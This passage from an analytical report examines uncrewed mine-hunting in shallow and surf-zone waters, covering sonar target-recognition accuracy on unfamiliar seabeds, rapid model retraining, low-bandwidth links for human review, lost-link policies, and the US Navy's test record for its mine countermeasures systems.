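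Moore, Hurt and Malof came closest to testing recognition on an unfamiliar seabed, because every test region was new to the network. But they published no scores for familiar regions, and they did not break the results down by region, so the 92% average could include a region where the network performed poorly.

Comparing their results with another experiment's does not fill the gap. Moore, Vetaw and Malof (2026), in *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks*, randomly split about 37,000 patches, including 1,660 targets, into two halves. Swin-Base reached an F1 of 93%, almost the same as in the test on new regions, but ResNet-152 reached at most 66%, compared with 90% in the new regions. A new seabed is unlikely to have raised its score that much, so differences in the data and training must have had a large effect.

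Zhang planned to train on one sonar frequency and test on the other, and reported a substantial loss of performance but published no figures for it. Tests across different seabeds are planned for later.

Other evidence suggests that a change of background can cause errors. Gerg and Monga (2022), in *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks*, inserted images of real targets into real seabeds that the networks had not seen. They also added focusing errors common in synthetic aperture sonar. Both changes could cause the networks to make errors, although people found the images easy to interpret. Many networks relied almost entirely on coarse patterns of light and dark, which may help explain the errors. The effect of these changes varied widely between network designs, so a good result for one network would not show that another is safe to use.

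*BenthicDINO* (2026) tested a larger change by training a model on unlabelled side-scan images of natural seabed, then using it to outline shipwrecks in images from a different sonar. Another part of the system still learned from labelled wreck images. The system did better than some networks trained fully on the wreck data, but worse than the best one, whose outlines overlapped the true wrecks by 44.5% on average. Because wrecks are far larger than mines and the system had seen labelled examples, this result cannot be used as the missing figure for mine detection.

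The Navy acknowledged in an SBIR request for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, that its current software suited uniform seabeds with little marine life and performed worse in coastal waters with more clutter.

Even a moderate drop in the detection rate would make a missed mine much more likely. If a network detects 92% of mines on a familiar seabed, the chance of missing at least one of the ten in the illustrative lane is about 57%. If detection falls to 80% on a new seabed, that chance rises to 89%. The 80% is an assumption, but a commander with no measurement from the new site cannot rule it out.

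The performance the Navy sought from industry in 2026 was well below the laboratory scores. In its *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge*, the Defense Innovation Unit preferred systems that correctly classified at least 60% of bottom mines, with a false alarm probability of at most 40%. The mines would be in water up to 300 m deep, less than 20% buried and surrounded by clutter, and the vehicle would have no satellite positioning. If the 40% is the share of clutter marked as mines, a system that just met both figures would miss four mines in the illustrative lane and produce 200 false contacts.

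### Other reasons a good score may not carry over

Developers can add simulated images when real ones are scarce. Simulations let them vary a mine's angle and surroundings cheaply, but usually simplify the echoes from rough sand or a munition covered in marine growth. Blanford and Williams warned in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers* that training on poor simulations may make a network worse at recognising real objects. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, adding synthetic patches slightly improved Mine-JEPA but reduced the score of another training method, BYOL, from 0.774 to 0.693.

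A new sonar produces different images even of the same seabed. A different frequency changes how strong the echoes are, how sharp edges look and how deep sound penetrates the sand. Developers want to reuse old images because collecting and labelling new ones is expensive, as Williams (2023) noted in *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data*. They still need labelled images from the new sonar to check whether the reuse works.

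Unfamiliar objects are a separate difficulty because a network trained only to separate targets from non-targets cannot label an object as unknown. A new type of mine may get a low score because it does not resemble the mines in the training data. Defenders may also disguise mines, and a test on undisguised mines would not measure how this affects detection.

A score is also easy to mistake for a probability. If a network is well calibrated, 90% of the contacts it scores at 0.9 are targets. Moore, Hurt and Malof described their networks as poorly calibrated. They had trained them with focal loss, which multiplies the usual error by (1 − p)², where p is the score for the correct answer. A patch with p = 0.9 counts for a hundredth as much as it otherwise would. This concentrates training on difficult patches but distorts the scores.

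More clutter per target can make even well-calibrated scores overconfident. Suppose a network is well calibrated on a mixture of 30 non-targets to 7 targets and gives a contact a score of 0.9. The odds that the contact is a target are then 9 to 1, compared with 7 to 30 before scoring, so the image has multiplied the odds by about 39. In the illustrative lane the starting odds are 10 to 500, and the same evidence gives a probability of only 44%. With 159 non-targets per target, the probability is 20%.

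An operator who read the score as 90% would be far too confident in the contact. Labelled contacts from the new site would let developers correct the scores, but a vehicle arriving at an unknown beach has none. Thresholds can also be too high. Zhang's detector had its highest F1 at a threshold of 0.182, so a crew that used the midpoint of 0.5 would probably have missed more objects.

### Sonar images in the surf

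Waves weaken the method first by blurring the image. Zhang noted that high seas can ruin a synthetic aperture image, and that a slow, carefully controlled survey may yield only a few dozen useful images a day. In the crawler trials at Duck, the average speed error was 13 cm per second. If uncorrected, that error would shift the sonar's estimated position by 13 mm in a tenth of a second, about eight times the error at which echoes at 240 kHz begin to cancel.

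Side-scan sonar does not combine pulses this way, so it does not need such precise motion, but a wave that turns the vehicle can still make a straight mine look bent or broken.

Bubbles absorb sound, which weakens the highlight, and scatter sound into the area that should be in shadow. In 2 m of water, reflections from the moving surface can also reach that area. A network that relies on shadows may then miss a mine that is fully exposed on the sand.

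If half of the 50 cm mine in the earlier example is buried in sand, its sonar shadow shrinks from 3.3 m to 1.6 m. A fully buried mine casts no shadow, and the high-frequency sound used for detailed images penetrates sand poorly. A towed electromagnetic sensor may still detect the mine if it contains enough metal.

A crawler also views the seabed from a very low angle. With the sonar 40 cm above the bottom, a sand ripple 10 cm high and 5 m away casts a shadow 1.7 m long. A field of ripples could hide small mines between them. An object taller than the sonar would cast a shadow to the edge of the image. A network trained on images from a submarine 5 m above the bottom would have had few examples of such views.

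The 2026 experiments measured none of these effects in the surf. They also used side-scan or synthetic aperture sonar, whereas the Bayonet's listed payloads include forward-looking sonar. That sonar can make an image from a single pulse, so it may cope better with jerky motion. However, its images look different, and the published detection rates do not apply to it.

*Sonar Image Datasets* (Gomes, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 public datasets in a table. Two include mines or mine-like objects, and another contains 74,437 forward-looking sonar records of unexploded ordnance. The table gives no water depths and does not identify any dataset as coming from the surf zone. The later SCTD 3.0 includes partly buried objects but is not labelled as surf data either. Until someone collects images in the surf zone with objects in known positions, developers can only test their software on simulated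 surf or on calmer water.

### Retraining with Project AMMO

The US Navy responds to changing seabeds and mines by retraining its software quickly. It began Project AMMO with the Defense Innovation Unit in 2022. ExecutiveBiz listed Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases as suppliers of tools for tracking, changing and redeploying recognition models on underwater drones. In June 2024, according to Verdict, the Navy and the unit announced that the new system was in place.

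To update the model, crews copy the sonar and camera data that a vehicle recorded on a mission, and people label a selection of the contacts. Developers then retrain the model, test it, convert it to run on the vehicle's computer, send it back to the vehicle and monitor its performance. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai* describes a monitoring tool that groups similar data, which can help developers spot new kinds of object.

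Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that the time needed to deploy an updated model had fallen from six months to less than a week. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit said one reason for retraining was that the seabeds of the Red Sea and Hawaii differ. Campbell also said the software had halved the time needed to search the ocean floor for mines, and that missions were two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors. Sailors still reviewed the images.

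In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its role. Thomas Robinson, the company's chief operating officer, said in Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. The company's own *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* puts retraining at six days, down from twelve months, and deployment at six days, down from six months.

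These figures measure the speed of retraining, not how well the updated models detect mines. Neither the Navy nor the companies appear to have published detection or false alarm rates from before and after retraining. It is also unclear whether the six days include collecting and labelling the new images.

Labelling may take much of the time. At the ratio of targets to patches in Moore, Hurt and Malof's validation set, one person would need to check about 16,000 patches to find 100 images of targets, which would take 22 hours at five seconds per patch. Some contacts also need optical identification before anyone can label them.

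The software cannot safely label the images by itself. If it has labeled a mine as a rock, retraining on that label reinforces the mistake. People also need to examine some of the data in which the software marked nothing. Otherwise the mines it missed never enter the new training set, and developers see only its errors on objects it marked.

More training can make a model worse. When Kwon and colleagues trained DINOv3 further on unlabelled sonar images, its score on the three-way task fell from 0.810 to 0.706. Developers therefore need to test every update on a set of labelled contacts before installing it on a vehicle. The set should include contacts from older sites as well as the new one, because a model adapted to rock may have become less reliable on sand.

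Updating a vehicle's recognition model also requires a communications link. Stored at four bytes per parameter, Swin-Base takes up about 350 megabytes. Sending it would take more than six days by acoustic modem at 5 kilobits per second, or about 46 minutes by radio at 1 megabit per second. The smallest version of Mine-JEPA, at 22 megabytes, would take about ten hours by acoustic modem or three minutes by radio. This is one reason for the Navy to send updates when drones surface. If an enemy is jamming the radio, the crew has to recover the vehicle or let it continue with the old model.

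Retraining in six days would be a large improvement for a force that has months to prepare, but it would help less on a beach where a storm can change the seabed in a day. Crews could instead place dummy mines on a similar beach shortly before a mission and test the existing model there. If the model detected all 20 of the dummy mines in a test, crews could be 95% confident that its detection rate in those conditions was at least 86%.

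## Human review over weak or broken links

A person who checks the software's contacts can reject some of the rocks it mistakes for mines on an unfamiliar seabed, but only if the sonar images arrive in time. Near a beach, an image may travel by sound, cable or radio, or stay on the vehicle until a crew recovers it. A small image can take 17 minutes to send by acoustic modem, compared with a tenth of a second over a good radio link. Several systems announced in 2026 include human review, but there appear to be no published results for any of them in surf or under jamming.

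### Sound in shallow water

An acoustic modem is the usual link to a submerged vehicle. Danckaers and Seto (2019) wanted to send images over 200 m. Their paper, *Transmission of images by unmanned underwater vehicles*, lists settings from 80 to 5,388 bits per second for one common modem, the slowest of which is the most reliable. The field modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) sent only 100 bits per second. Those in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) could send up to 13,900 bits per second and had a maximum range of 3,500 m, although a modem is unlikely to reach its top speed at its greatest range.

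Waves make these rates harder to achieve. For *Surface wave focusing and acoustic communications in the surf zone*, Preisig and Deane (2004) sent signals between fixed instruments 38 m apart near Scripps Pier in California. The water was about 6 m deep, which the US Navy would call very shallow water. As each wave passed, its crest acted like a curved mirror and focused the reflected sound. Some reflections were up to 7 dB stronger than the direct signal, or about five times as powerful, and they came and went within a few hundred milliseconds.

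The echoes were spread over about 7 milliseconds. At the 24,000 symbols per second used in the test, an echo of one symbol could overlap with about 170 later symbols. A fast modem has to keep estimating the pattern of echoes to separate the symbols, and these estimates were worst when wave crests passed overhead. Slower signals are less affected because each symbol can last longer than the echo spread.

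Conditions are probably worse closer to the beach. Deane's *Acoustic measurements of breaking waves in the surf zone* reports strong noise directly under breaking waves in 2 m of water. The National Research Council concluded that sound from an offshore sonar cannot get through the breakers, so an offshore modem probably cannot reach a crawler inside them either.

Developers can test modems on recorded conditions before going to sea. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) includes recordings from water 8 to 20 m deep near a busy shipping channel off Singapore. Testing a modem for the surf this way would require recordings from beneath breaking waves.

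Seawater blocks radio, but light can carry data much faster than sound over short distances, according to *Underwater Optical Wireless Communications, Networking, and Localization* (2018). In surf with visibility below 1 m, an optical link would work only at very close range.

### Cables, buoys, boats and recovery

A fibre-optic tether can carry live video and sonar. It is immune to radio jamming and emits no signal an enemy could detect, so its main weaknesses in the surf are mechanical. The operator also has to be at the other end of the tether or connect to that end by another link.

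A buoy on a short cable lets a crawler use radio, which can carry a megabit per second or more. With the antenna 1 m and the receiver 2 m above a calm sea, the horizon limits the range to about 10 km. In the surf, the antenna may drop behind wave crests, and waves may wash over it. Jamming can block the signal even in calm water.

Boats can relay messages by receiving them as sound and passing them on by radio, so the underwater vehicle doesn't need an antenna. But surf noise can break the acoustic part of the link, and jamming can break the radio part. If each part works 80% of the time, independently of the other, the whole link works only 64%. The boat also has to stay within acoustic range, and breakers may put a crawler beyond its reach.

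The last option is to recover the vehicle and copy its data, which gives people the whole recording without any transmission during the search. But Danckaers and Seto point out that nobody can give the vehicle a new task during recovery, or send another vehicle to an object recorded only on the first one. Todd, Rodriguez Pinto and colleagues write in *Advanced Autonomy for UUV Based SAS* that analysts traditionally review the data before planning a second trip to photograph an object, and that navigation drift can cause the vehicle to miss the object on that trip.

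Transmitting can reveal a vehicle. An enemy can detect a signal without decoding it, so a hydrophone may pick up a modem from beyond the modem's working range. Breaking waves block sound in both directions, so they may hide a crawler's modem from hydrophones offshore. Direction finders can locate a buoy's radio, lookouts may see a relay boat, and a recovery crew has to approach the beach.

*Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (2019) describes a way to reduce transmissions by having the vehicle and the control centre stay silent as long as the measurements match a prediction. But in a minefield, silence could also mean that noise is blocking the signal or that a mine has destroyed the vehicle. A short scheduled message would show that the vehicle was still working. At 80 bits per second, a 32-byte packet takes about three seconds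 to send.

### Sending the contacts

A sonar image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, holds 80,000 bits and takes 80 seconds to send at 1 kilobit per second. Sending one image for each of the 34 contacts in the illustrative lane would take about 45 minutes, half the longest time the 2001 Marine Corps requirement allowed for clearing a lane.

The table shows how much link speed affects transmission time. The last column gives the time to send the full side-scan recording from a half-hour survey, which Danckaers and Seto put at about 80 megabytes. The times don't account for errors or repeated messages.

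| Link speed | One image | 34 images | Full half-hour recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits per second | 17 minutes | 9.4 hours | 93 days |
| 498 bits per second | 2.7 minutes | 91 minutes | 15 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | 80 seconds | 45 minutes | 7.4 days |
| 5,388 bits per second | 15 seconds | 8 minutes | 33 hours |
| 13,900 bits per second | 6 seconds | 3 minutes | 13 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 0.1 seconds | 3 seconds | 11 minutes |

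Real images may be larger. The ones Danckaers and Seto worked with were hundreds of kilobytes each, and a 300-kilobyte image would take 40 minutes at 1 kilobit per second. They therefore compressed the images by dividing them into small square tiles. The vehicle and the receiver have the same codebook of standard tiles, and the vehicle sends only the number of the standard tile closest to each real one. The software measures closeness by

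d = √Σ(Tⱼ − Cⱼ)²

where T is the real tile, C is a standard tile and the sum covers all their pixels.

For example, suppose the software divides the 100 by 100 pixel image into 100 tiles and the codebook contains 4,096 standard tiles. Each tile number takes 12 bits, so the image shrinks from 80,000 bits to 1,200. Even at 80 bits per second, sending the images of all 34 contacts would take less than nine minutes.

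After tank tests and several sea trials, Danckaers and Seto reported that trained operators could recognise targets as well in the received images as in the originals. They left a controlled study of operators to later work, so it is unclear how many mines operators might miss because of compression. The receiver can build images only from the tiles in the codebook, so an unusual mine might end up looking like ordinary seabed.

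Lost packets are another problem. At the slowest setting, an uncompressed 100 by 100 pixel image needs 313 packets. If each has an independent 99% chance of arriving, the chance that they all arrive is about 4%. The modem can resend missing packets, but waiting for each acknowledgement may take seconds. Danckaers and Seto accepted gaps instead, since an image with a few missing pieces is usually still useful, though much less so if a missing piece contained the mine.

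The operator's reply, whether an approval or an order to stop, fits in a single packet, so the operator can send it at the slowest and most reliable setting. A vehicle may therefore receive an approval even when the link is too poor for it to send the image. An operator short of time might then approve a contact from its position and score alone. The reply also needs a secret code so that an enemy cannot forge it.

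### What the reviewer does not see

If each pixel covers 5 cm of seabed, a 100 by 100 pixel image covers a square 5 m on a side. Covering the illustrative lane would take 2,000 such images, and sending them all at 1 kilobit per second would take 44 hours. The reviewer receives only the 34 images that the software chose, and so does not see the tenth mine, which the software did not mark.

Checking 34 more images at random would take another 45 minutes and have less than a 2% chance of including that mine. Random checks are more useful for finding general problems, such as a blocked sonar or images blurred by waves. When the link is slow, searching the full recording for the missing mine usually requires recovering the vehicle.

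A slow link can also force the software to choose which of its marked contacts to send. The system that Danckaers and Seto built sends the images it scores as most likely to show a mine. In 20 minutes at 1 kilobit per second, such a system could send images of 15 of the 34 contacts. If the scores are good, these might include all nine marked mines. But an unfamiliar type of mine may score low and remain unsent when time runs out.

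Small images also leave out the surroundings. Several faint objects at regular intervals may be a line of mines, even if each one looks like a stone by itself. Sending a list of all 34 positions would take about two seconds and might reveal the pattern. Sending a coarse image of the whole lane, with 50 cm pixels, would take 27 minutes and could show gaps in coverage, but a typical mine would fill about one pixel.

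### Bedrock: review between survey lines

Bedrock Ocean Exploration, a Californian survey company, announced in November 2026 that its uncrewed submarines now run target recognition onboard. According to its press release, which Seapower published as *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), the software usually processes a completed survey line in less than a minute. When the vehicle surfaces, it sends the position and side-scan image of each contact ashore. The whole process usually takes less than five minutes.

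Experts then accept, reject or annotate the contacts while the vehicle is still on site. Bridgit Boulahanis, Bedrock's head of data and solutions, said that "a list of coordinates from an algorithm isn't a true contact". In the announced process, the experts approve only the record of what is on the seabed, and nothing is destroyed.

Reviewers can view the images without the software's marks, and they also receive snapshots from the vehicle's sonars and magnetometer. They may therefore notice an object the software missed, depending on how much of the seabed the snapshots cover.

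The link must be radio or satellite because the vehicle surfaces to use it, but Bedrock does not appear to have specified which. It also has not published a detection rate or a jamming test. The design suits friendly water, where surfacing after every line carries little risk. Off a defended beach, each surfacing could reveal the vehicle, and jamming would prevent it from sending its images.

### HII and Thales: from search to identification

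Seapower's *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026) describes a longer chain of tasks, demonstrated by the shipbuilder HII and the defence company Thales. An HII REMUS 620 submarine searched with a Thales sonar that views objects from several angles. Operators in a portable command centre used recognition software to classify and locate mine-like objects. A remotely operated vehicle called ANGLER then found the objects again so people could identify them visually.

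The companies call the system autonomous, but people made the classification and the vehicle that approached the mine was remotely operated. They also say ANGLER provides the means to neutralise a mine, but this does not establish that it destroyed one in the demonstration. It is unclear from the account who would approve an explosion.

The companies do not appear to have published the water depth, the communications link, the position error or any test under jamming. If the operators received the sonar data only after recovering the submarine, jamming would hardly have affected that step. Controlling ANGLER remotely would still have required a working link.

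### The Navy's prize challenge

In May 2026 the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened a competition for uncrewed systems that could find or destroy mines from a distance. The prizes totaled $10 million (DIU, 2026). Companies could enter one or more of three tracks: destroying mines near the surface or floating on cables, detecting mines on the bottom, and destroying mines on the bottom.

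The Defense Innovation Unit invited systems that were "fully autonomous or tethered with operator-in-the-loop". The detailed instructions for both destruction tracks include sending an operations centre enough data to identify the mine, then waiting for a person's authorisation. On its own, "fully autonomous" would allow a machine to destroy a mine without human approval, but the phrase is consistent with the instructions if it covers only the search and approach.

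The unit wanted the requests to travel over poor, encrypted links, with no more than three operator decisions per track. It also wanted systems that could work under jamming and spoofing and without satellite positioning. These attributes were highly desired but not required. The tests covered mines on the bottom at depths of up to 300 m and mines higher in the water, so even a good result would not apply directly to the surf zone.

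For bottom mines, the unit preferred at least a 60% chance of reacquiring the target and a 70% chance of destroying it. If the second figure applies only to mines the system has reacquired, a system that met both figures exactly would destroy 42% of its assigned mines. For mines nearer the surface, the unit preferred 60% for each, which would give 36% on the same assumption.

The winners were BeeX, BlackSea Technologies and Vatn Systems (Ceder, 2026, *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology*). Eighty companies applied and 11 competed. The Navy said the winners had proved that their technology could locate, identify and destroy underwater mines, but it does not appear to have published success rates or said whether it jammed the links during the tests. The schedule gave government analysts two weeks to study the results, so more detailed figures probably exist.

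Public information about the entries comes mainly from manufacturers. Naval Technology reported that Vatn was entering its SIGURD system in the challenge. SIGURD uses one version of a small submarine to search with side-scan sonar and another to attack confirmed targets. According to Marine Technology News' *Vatn Systems Launches Autonomous Mine Countermeasure System* (2026), operators can choose whether the attacking vehicle waits for a person's approval or engages fully autonomously. The fully autonomous mode would keep working if a link failed, but it would remove the approval step that the prize instructions asked for. Vatn says SIGURD detected and intercepted inert mines in tests, but gives no detection rate or details of the link.

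BeeX makes a hovering submarine that needs little operator input and can work without a tether, according to Maritime Journal's *BeeX to Demonstrate Autonomous Subsea Inspection Drone A.IKANBILIS at Oceanology International 2026*. BlackSea is known for uncrewed boats, including one that is 4.9 m long and can carry up to 450 kg (Camargos Pereira, 2026, *SOF Week 2026*). Such a boat could carry a relay or a smaller underwater vehicle, but BlackSea does not appear to have described its entry. It is also unclear who approved what in either company's tests.

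VideoRay's *Breaching the Barriers* (2026), a sponsored interview, gives more detail on an entry from AEVEX and VideoRay, in which an uncrewed boat launches a tethered vehicle while the operators stay over the horizon. The tether protects the link between the vehicle and the boat from jamming, but the operators still need a connection to the boat. VideoRay does not specify that connection or report a jamming test. It calls AEVEX a prize recipient, although AEVEX is not one of the three named winners. This may refer to the payment of up to $200,000 that each company received for being selected to compete.

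### When the link fails

In *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025), the operator can send an acoustic command to abort a vehicle's mission. The command cannot reach the vehicle once the link has failed, so the vehicle needs instructions for that case before launch. The table lists its main options.

| Action | Main risks | What people must authorise beforehand |
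|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Sand may bury the vehicle, and the search remains unfinished | How long to wait, and where |
| Return | The route may cross mines or lead an enemy to the recovery crew | The route and meeting point |
| Continue searching | Position errors grow, and losing the vehicle means losing its data | Limits on area, time and position error |
| Mark the object | The marker may drift, reveal the search or set off the mine | The type of marker, and how close the vehicle may go |
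| Neutralise | The explosion may destroy the wrong object or injure someone nearby | The target, area and period, or a general permission to engage |

The software must first distinguish a failed link from a few lost messages. Suppose the vehicle expects a message every minute and random noise blocks one in five. If it declares the link failed after three missing messages in a row, it has about a 30% chance of doing so wrongly within an hour. Waiting for five reduces this to about 1.4%, but a crawler would drive another 90 m in the extra two minutes. Large waves often arrive in groups, so losses in the surf may come in bursts and make wrong declarations more common.

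A predictable response to a lost link also gives the enemy some control over the vehicle. A jammer can end the search without damaging anything if the vehicle always returns, or strand it in the surf if it always stops. Continuing to search avoids both problems and is probably the best default while the vehicle has a good position estimate. A crawler that estimates its position from track speed might exceed a 5 m error limit within a minute and would then need another rule.

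Marking an object could help a second vehicle find it, but an acoustic marker makes noise and a floating one is visible. The first vehicle may also have to move closer to the mine to place the marker. Recording the object's position and a sonar image is safer if the first vehicle is likely to return.

Neutralisation needs the most specific permission because nobody can undo an explosion. The US directive on autonomous weapons is also relevant to who may give that permission. An approval sent before the link failed can become unsafe because the vehicle may return to the wrong object. Each approval should therefore apply to a particular object and expire after a set time. The vehicle should also compare a new sonar image with the one the operator saw and, if they do not match, wait for a person to decide.

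A vehicle that regains the link should send its position and a record of its actions before any images. The position and record take only a few seconds to send at 1 kilobit per second. If the vehicle has destroyed something or left an area unsearched, the commander needs to know before sending anyone else into the lane.

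## The test record of the US Navy's uncrewed mine-hunting systems

Companies supplied most of the public information on the human review systems announced in 2026. The mine countermeasures package for the US Navy's Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, has a longer and more independent test record. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which evaluates weapons independently of the services that buy them, has followed the package for more than a decade. In March 2026, DOT&E still could not determine whether it was effective, although the Navy had certified it nine months earlier to help replace older minehunters in the Middle East.

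The public results come from trials at sea or, for an airborne camera called COBRA, over a beach, and none come from breaking waves. Testers can learn fairly quickly how often a vehicle breaks down, but need far more work to learn how many mines it misses. The trials still matter for the surf zone because the same difficulty would arise there.

### The parts of the package

The ship stays outside the minefield and sends out helicopters and boats. A crewed MH-60S helicopter carries a laser that detects mines near the surface. The same type of helicopter can instead lower a neutraliser, which launches small expendable vehicles to destroy mines. The helicopter's crew controls these vehicles through a fibre-optic cable.

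The other two parts share an uncrewed boat, which can tow either a mine-hunting sonar or sweep gear. The sweep gear is a magnetic cable and a noise generator that imitate a passing ship to set off influence mines. The boat follows a planned route while a remote operator watches through its radar and cameras. Barracuda, a mine neutraliser for the boat, is still in development.

### What testers could not determine

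DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025, so it contains no results from the 2026 clearance of the Strait of Hormuz. Its chapter on the ship, *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, records no operational tests of the package that year. Operational tests use ordinary military crews in realistic conditions, while developmental tests help engineers improve a system.

The main gap in the test record is that the Navy fielded the laser detector and the airborne neutraliser in fiscal 2016 without completing their initial operational tests. The Navy later supplied some data from fleet use, but not enough for DOT&E to judge the package's effectiveness. Both systems had shown low reliability before fielding, and testers lacked the data to tell whether it had improved. The programme office did not intend to run the missing tests.

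Resistance to cyber attack was also unclear. A Navy team had tested security aboard the USS Canberra, but DOT&E considered the test too limited. The Navy had postponed a fuller evaluation because the equipment was unavailable, and the funding for it expired at the end of fiscal 2024, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* chapter for that year. An intruder who could alter recorded positions or delete contacts might make an incomplete search look complete, so the limited testing affects trust in the search results as well as in the boat.

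There is not enough data to determine whether the package works, so neither the Navy's confidence in it nor its critics' doubts rest on a completed test.

### The certification and the Navy's defence

In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified that the package, together with the Navy's remaining expeditionary mine countermeasures units, met mine countermeasures requirements in the US Central Command area, which includes the Persian Gulf. The certification supported retiring the Avenger-class minehunters and MH-53E helicopters there. The Avengers' wooden hulls let them work inside a minefield, while the aluminium Littoral Combat Ship has to stay outside (Military Times, 2026).

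The combination could meet the requirements even if the package had gaps, since divers, for example, might destroy mines that the neutraliser cannot. But the Navy does not appear to have published the evidence behind the certification, and it had not responded to Military Times when the article appeared. Of the retired officers, Mike Sparks, who once commanded a minesweeper in the Gulf, expected the package to succeed, while Anthony Cowden doubted that it could match the Avengers.

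The Navy defended its approach more fully in 2018, in response to the DoD Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Navy's Mine Countermeasures Mission Package* (2018). The Inspector General had objected that the Navy declared the laser detector, the neutraliser and COBRA ready for initial use before showing that they were effective. For the first two, the Navy's own requirements defined readiness as successful completion of initial operational testing, but the Navy acknowledged in the memoranda declaring them ready that this testing was incomplete.

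The Assistant Secretary of the Navy replied that all three systems had met or exceeded their primary requirements, and that delay would slow the replacement of ageing ships. Senior officials added that the best way to find and fix the equipment's faults was to let training squadrons use it. The squadrons using the laser detector and neutraliser had reported no problems.

This argument is reasonable for breakdowns, which crews notice, but much weaker for missed mines. A squadron that finds five mines cannot tell whether it missed any unless someone placed the mines and kept count. Nine years after the Navy fielded the two airborne systems, data from their use were still not enough to determine how well they performed.

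### Breakdowns in the sweep system

Test results for the sweep gear are more complete. DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* for fiscal 2022 put the system's operational availability from the ship, the share of time it was ready for use, at 29%. This was well below the Navy's minimum, and DOT&E rated the system unsuitable for sustained operations. If each system's readiness were independent, a commander would need nine of them for a 95% chance that at least one was ready.

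The system worked against a limited set of simulated enemy mines, but its success rates are secret. In the fiscal 2021 edition, DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* had also reported that the system successfully activated simulated mines but had problems that might limit its use. A system that can sweep mines may therefore still be unavailable on most days.

Breakdowns can also leave testers with less evidence about performance. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Controlled’ report paints rough picture for Navy’s unmanned mine-clearing vessel* (2022), problems in the 2021 trials kept the Navy from collecting some of the data it needed. DOT&E considered the completed tests adequate overall but recommended more tests against mine types the trials had left out.

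A Navy official said the service had dealt with the reliability problems, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Has Fixed UISS Reliability Issues In DOT&E Report*. But DOT&E kept the unsuitable rating in its fiscal 2025 report, citing its 2022 assessment. The repairs may have worked, but no published operational test appears to confirm it.

### The Remote Minehunting System

The reliability figure for the package's earlier mine hunter, the Remote Minehunting System, could change depending on what was counted. The system was a diesel-powered vehicle that travelled partly submerged and towed an older version of the sonar. Its development began in the 1990s. According to DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)*, the Navy suspended the system's operational test in 2007 and cancelled the next one in 2008 because the system was too unreliable.

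A later programme to improve the vehicle set a target of 75 hours of operation between failures serious enough to affect a mission. In its fiscal 2013 report, DOT&E judged that the contractor's test method had inflated the measured time between failures by at least a factor of two. The method counted hours spent analysing data after the vehicle had stopped, left out several critical failures, and allowed extra maintenance that took no more than two hours. The vehicle also ran from shore in mild conditions, without the stress of launch and recovery by a ship.

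Suppose a vehicle operates for 100 hours and has five serious failures, an average of one every 20 hours. If analysts add 100 hours of desk work to the operating time, the average becomes one every 40 hours. If they also exclude two of the failures, it becomes one about every 67 hours, although the vehicle has not changed.

DOT&E published results from three later trials in its fiscal 2015 report. The ranges in the table are 80% confidence intervals, which allow for chance variation in the number of failures.

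| Trial of the Remote Minehunting System | Operating hours | Serious failures | Hours between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboard ship, September–October 2014 | 139 | 6 | 23 (13–44) |
| From shore, January–March 2015 | 163 | 8 | 20 (13–35) |
| Aboard ship, April–August 2015 | 266 | 17 | 16 (11–22) |

All three ranges lie well below 75 hours. They overlap, so they do not show that the system was getting worse, but they do not show improvement either. If failures occur at a constant rate, a system that averages 75 hours between failures has a 73% chance of completing a 24-hour mission without one. If the average is 16 hours, the chance is about 22%.

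In the last trial, in the Gulf of Mexico, four vehicles completed 94 hours of mine hunting in nearly five months. Six times, the ship could not recover a vehicle and a support boat had to tow it to port. Shore staff spent 38 hours on maintenance, including preparations for the trial, for every hour of mine hunting. DOT&E's account does not give the water depth or the horizontal error in the vehicles' positions.

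Communications failed often, with no report of jamming. The vehicle could search beyond the horizon by itself, but it needed to be within line of sight of the ship to revisit and identify a contact on the bottom. If the ship had also needed to clear mines from the waters where it waited, the operation would have taken nearly three times as long. Once, when the line-of-sight link failed, the crew tried to recover the vehicle over the slower link, and the resulting damage took months to repair.

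In August 2015 the director of the test office, Michael Gilmore, advised against reporting the Navy's own reliability estimates to Congress, according to Defense News (2015). The Navy replied that it was adding inspections, spare parts and training, and would further improve later vehicles. The Navy cancelled the system in 2016. Defense Daily reported that officials still thought the system performed well when it was available, and were considering other vehicles to tow the sonar. The uncrewed boat now tows the sonar.

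### Finding mines is a separate question

The officials' defence would not have been enough even if the vehicle had stopped breaking down, because reliability tests measure only how long a machine keeps working. Detection tests measure what it finds during that time. A missed mine is more dangerous than a serious breakdown, because operators usually know which area a breakdown left unsearched, whereas an area with a missed mine looks clear.

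In earlier trials from a helicopter, the Remote Minehunting System's sonar marked too many harmless objects as mine-like in two of its three search modes, and the errors in its depth estimates exceeded the Navy's limits in all three. Crews could remove many false contacts by searching the area again and comparing the results, but this slowed the operation and did not work well in all conditions.

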